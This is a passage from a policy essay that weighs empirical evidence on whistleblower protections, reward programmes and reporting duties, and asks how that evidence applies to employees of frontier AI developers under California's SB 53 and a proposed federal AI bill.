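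This evidence counts against the view of some supporters of the federal AI bill that double back pay is a good substitute for punitive damages. It isn't conclusive, because states that allowed punitive damages may have been stricter with employers in other ways. The judge-made claims also protected injured workers who sought compensation, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to whistleblowing. But it is mildly good news for Hanna, since California already gives her the kind of claim that seems to have worked.

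The benefit was larger in unionised workplaces, probably because unions tell workers about their rights and help them complain. Few AI researchers belong to a union. Non-profits such as AIWI could provide some of this support, though they have no right to negotiate with the employer.

In *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, Bozos found that after states passed laws letting people quickly defeat lawsuits meant to silence them, injuries fell at workplaces in those states compared with the same companies' workplaces elsewhere. The drop was larger where the law was stronger and in industries where workers change jobs easily. These laws protect speech in general, so the result supports protecting employees who speak up more than it supports any particular remedy for retaliation.

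The evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley is less encouraging. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that its protections led more employees to expose fraud. The share of frauds first exposed by employees fell from 18% before the act to 13% after it. They suggest that protecting an employee's current job does little about hostile colleagues or lost promotions, and doesn't help the employee if the company goes bankrupt once the fraud comes out.

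But the employees' share would have fallen even if just as many of them had spoken up, because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period. The sample also ended in 2004, when the act was two years old and few employees had seen anyone win under it.

### What the laboratory adds

Field researchers can only count the wrongdoing that somebody discovers, while laboratory researchers can see all of it, as well as false reports and honest employees who say nothing. Mechtenberg and colleagues had 648 people play a workplace game in 30-round sessions. The computer made some employees more productive than their replacements and others less productive, so employers had a financial reason to dismiss only the less productive ones.

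Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported them, even though they lost money by doing so. Productive employees who had not reported almost always kept their jobs. This suggests that some employers retaliate simply out of anger. A manager willing to lose money to punish a whistleblower may not care much about the company's expected damages either.

When reporting brought protection, productive employees reported real misconduct 89% of the time, up from 64% without it. Less productive employees, who could otherwise expect dismissal, reported real misconduct 97% of the time. When no misconduct had happened, they still reported it 81% of the time, up from 23%. False reports also rose among productive employees, from 14% to 38%, even though they did not need protection to keep their jobs.

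The size of those increases probably reflects the game more than what would happen at AI companies, where an employee who invents a danger has to describe it to people who can check.

### How reward programmes work

The two main federal reward programmes work differently. Under Dodd-Frank, if an employee gives the SEC original information about a securities violation that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the employee 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Under the False Claims Act, the employee files a lawsuit on the government's behalf, called a *qui tam* suit, and keeps it secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take over. If the case succeeds, the company pays up to three times the government's loss, and the employee normally receives 15% to 30% of the recovery.

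Outside these programmes, inside information is hard to sell. Dyck and colleagues describe how Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit from what he knew. He approached a short seller, a newspaper and the government, but earned only a small consulting contract from a lawyer.

They found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where *qui tam* suits are common because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for regulation and for how many layers of management companies had. Health care also had a smaller share of frivolous shareholder lawsuits, which they take as a sign that rewards don't produce false claims. This is weak evidence, because a shareholder lawsuit is not an employee's claim for a reward. The industries also differ in many other ways, such as how many nurses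 and clerks see the bills.

The three whistleblowers in the sample whose *qui tam* suits had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. More typical rewards are much smaller. Dey and colleagues put the expected payment at around $140,000, which would cover the income loss they measured for more than 20 years but would equal three months' pay for Hanna.

In 2022, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether the Dodd-Frank whistleblower programme prevented accounting fraud. They compared companies that the programme newly exposed to rewards with companies already exposed through state versions of the False Claims Act. Fraud became about 12% to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* reports Lee's conclusion that such laws can help deter fraud. But Dodd-Frank introduced rewards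 and stronger protection against retaliation together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Researchers can also count only the fraud that is detected.

### Rewards, duties and protection compared

Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tried to separate these incentives in 2010 by asking more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct under different laws. Some read about a law that protected whistleblowers, some about a law that required employees to report, and others about a law that paid them to report. Money mattered most to people who did not find the misconduct very serious. For people who found it seriously wrong, a legal duty could be enough, and a small payment sometimes made them less willing to report, perhaps because it made a moral act seem like a transaction. A weakness of the study is that the employees were responding to a survey and did not have their jobs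 at stake.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2020, Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that rewards increased reporting without much reducing people's other motives. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that the experiment left out false reports, retaliation by the employer and investigators who decide for themselves whether to act. It therefore tested the benefits of rewards better than their drawbacks. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, survey the economic theory and conclude that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects.

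Safety researchers who worry about catastrophes probably resemble Feldman and Lobel's second group, so a small reward might do little to motivate them and a duty to report might do more. A duty would also let an employee tell angry colleagues that the law left her no choice. Fear of legal liability already motivates some people. Dyck and colleagues thought it was relevant for 35% of the employees who gave their names.

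The same researchers' work on auditors provides some evidence about the effect of duties. New standards in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and the share of exposed frauds that auditors uncovered jumped around the same time. But Congress was also reforming the profession, and Enron's auditor had just collapsed, so the new standards may not have caused the jump.

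Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client in the same year or soon after, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud somebody else exposed. Outside evaluators of AI models are in much the same position, because the developer decides whether to invite them back. If Congress required evaluators to report dangers but didn't protect their access to models, developers might prefer the evaluators who found the fewest.

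### Why AI risks leave little to share

Both federal reward programmes pay the whistleblower from money recovered from the wrongdoer, but many reports about AI would not lead to a recovery.

| What the employee reports | Money the government could collect | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The company lied to investors about a model's safety | SEC penalties | 10% to 30%, if penalties exceed $1 million |
| The company lied to the Pentagon about a model it sold | Up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties | Usually 15% to 30% |
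| A large developer skipped a test promised in its safety framework | Up to $1 million under SB 53 | None |
| A model gives dangerous advice, but nobody has broken a rule | None | None |

California could add a reward to the third row, though the cap on the penalty would keep it small. A percentage reward, such as 30%, would be useless in the fourth row because there is no penalty to take it from. The federal AI bill would not change this because, as Gitau and colleagues point out, some of the dangers it covers violate no other law and so carry no penalty.

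A legislature could instead pay fixed awards from a public fund for warnings that prove accurate, but officials would need a way to decide which ones had. If Hanna's company delayed its model and fixed the fault after her report, that would be good evidence she was right. If it released the model and nothing happened for a year, she might have been wrong, or luck might have prevented harm. The fund could avoid that question by paying for reports that independent experts judged well founded at the time, but it would need experts who were not hoping to work for the same developers.

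### What employees fear and what they know

A remedy can encourage only employees who know about it and believe it works. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblower programmes, or unsure that anyone will investigate. Fear of retaliation is common even where the law is old and simple. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of workers feared losing their job if they claimed compensation for an injury. They also cite a 1990 study in which fewer than 10% of OSHA inspectors thought workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

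Telling employees about their rights may not always encourage them to report. The magazine CFO reported on an experiment in which explicit promises that reporting would not lead to retaliation appeared to make people less willing to report. Such a promise may remind people of a threat they had not considered. This is a reason to keep SB 53's notices to employees practical. An employee learns more from the Attorney General's address and a statement that she does not need permission to report than from a list of punishments her employer promises not to inflict.

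Public statements by AI company staff are a poor measure of how many fear retaliation. The OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously presumably feared the consequences, but people who sign open letters are not typical. A useful survey would measure fear and knowledge separately. It could ask whether an employee expects to lose her job, shares or visa if she reports, and then test whether she knows that she may write to the Attorney General without telling the company. It would also have to reach staff through someone other than their employer, because the answers of those who suspect the company can read them are the most important to collect.

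### What carries over to AI companies

Nearly all of this evidence concerns conduct that was already illegal or injuries that someone could count. An investigator can find a false invoice in the accounts, and in the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, every investigation revealed with certainty whether the employer had misbehaved. Reports about AI models may be harder to verify. If Hanna reports that a model gives expert-level help with a weapon, two competent biologists may read the same transcript and disagree about whether it does.

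The evidence should therefore apply better to Ravi's report than to Hanna's. Ravi says that the company skipped a test it had promised, and an official with a subpoena can ask for the result. His case is similar to that of a factory worker who reports a missing inspection. SB 53 makes the two cases more alike by requiring large developers to write their promises down.

What protection can achieve also depends on whether officials can check a report. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025), employees prompt more than half of OSHA's inspections. An OSHA inspector can visit a factory, look at a machine and order the owner to fix it. When employees in the workplace safety studies gained protection, an agency already knew how to handle their complaints. If California's officials can't evaluate a warning about a model, the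 same protection may lead to more reports without making models safer.

Other employers want to hire AI researchers, an advantage that most of the people in these studies lack. California also refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. Bozos's result on industries where workers change jobs easily suggests that protection works well for such people. Similarly, Dyck and colleagues found that half of the financial analysts who exposed a fraud were already among the top-ranked in their field, compared with about 10% of other analysts covering the same companies. People seem readier to speak when they can withstand the consequences, or perhaps others listen only to people in that position.

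But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a researcher who offends one may worry about all of them. In the False Claims Act sample, 35% of whistleblowers changed industry for their next job. A billing clerk can leave a hospital and do similar work for a retailer, but if Hanna changed industry she would have to give up testing frontier models, which may be the reason she took the job. Ravi's position is worse because his visa leaves him 60 days to find a sponsor. Moving would also cost both of them their unvested shares, even if a rival matched their salary.

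Butler, Serra and Spagnolo found that expecting to be judged by others made people more willing to report when the public understood the harm, and less willing when it did not. Most people can see why a hospital shouldn't bill for treatment it never gave, but a researcher who delays a popular product because of a test result that few outsiders can interpret may get more blame than thanks.

Nobody will be able to repeat the workplace injury study for AI catastrophes. American workplaces have thousands of serious accidents a year, enough for researchers to detect a fall of 12%. If a law reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.88%, several decades would probably pass without a catastrophe whether or not the law existed. Researchers would have to count something more common, such as skipped tests or critical safety incidents. Those counts could also mislead, because better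 protection might increase the number of reported incidents while reducing the number that actually occurred. Johnson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by looking at violations found in inspections that OSHA had scheduled without any complaint. California could do something similar by auditing a random sample of developers' safety tests each year, whether or not an employee had reported anything.
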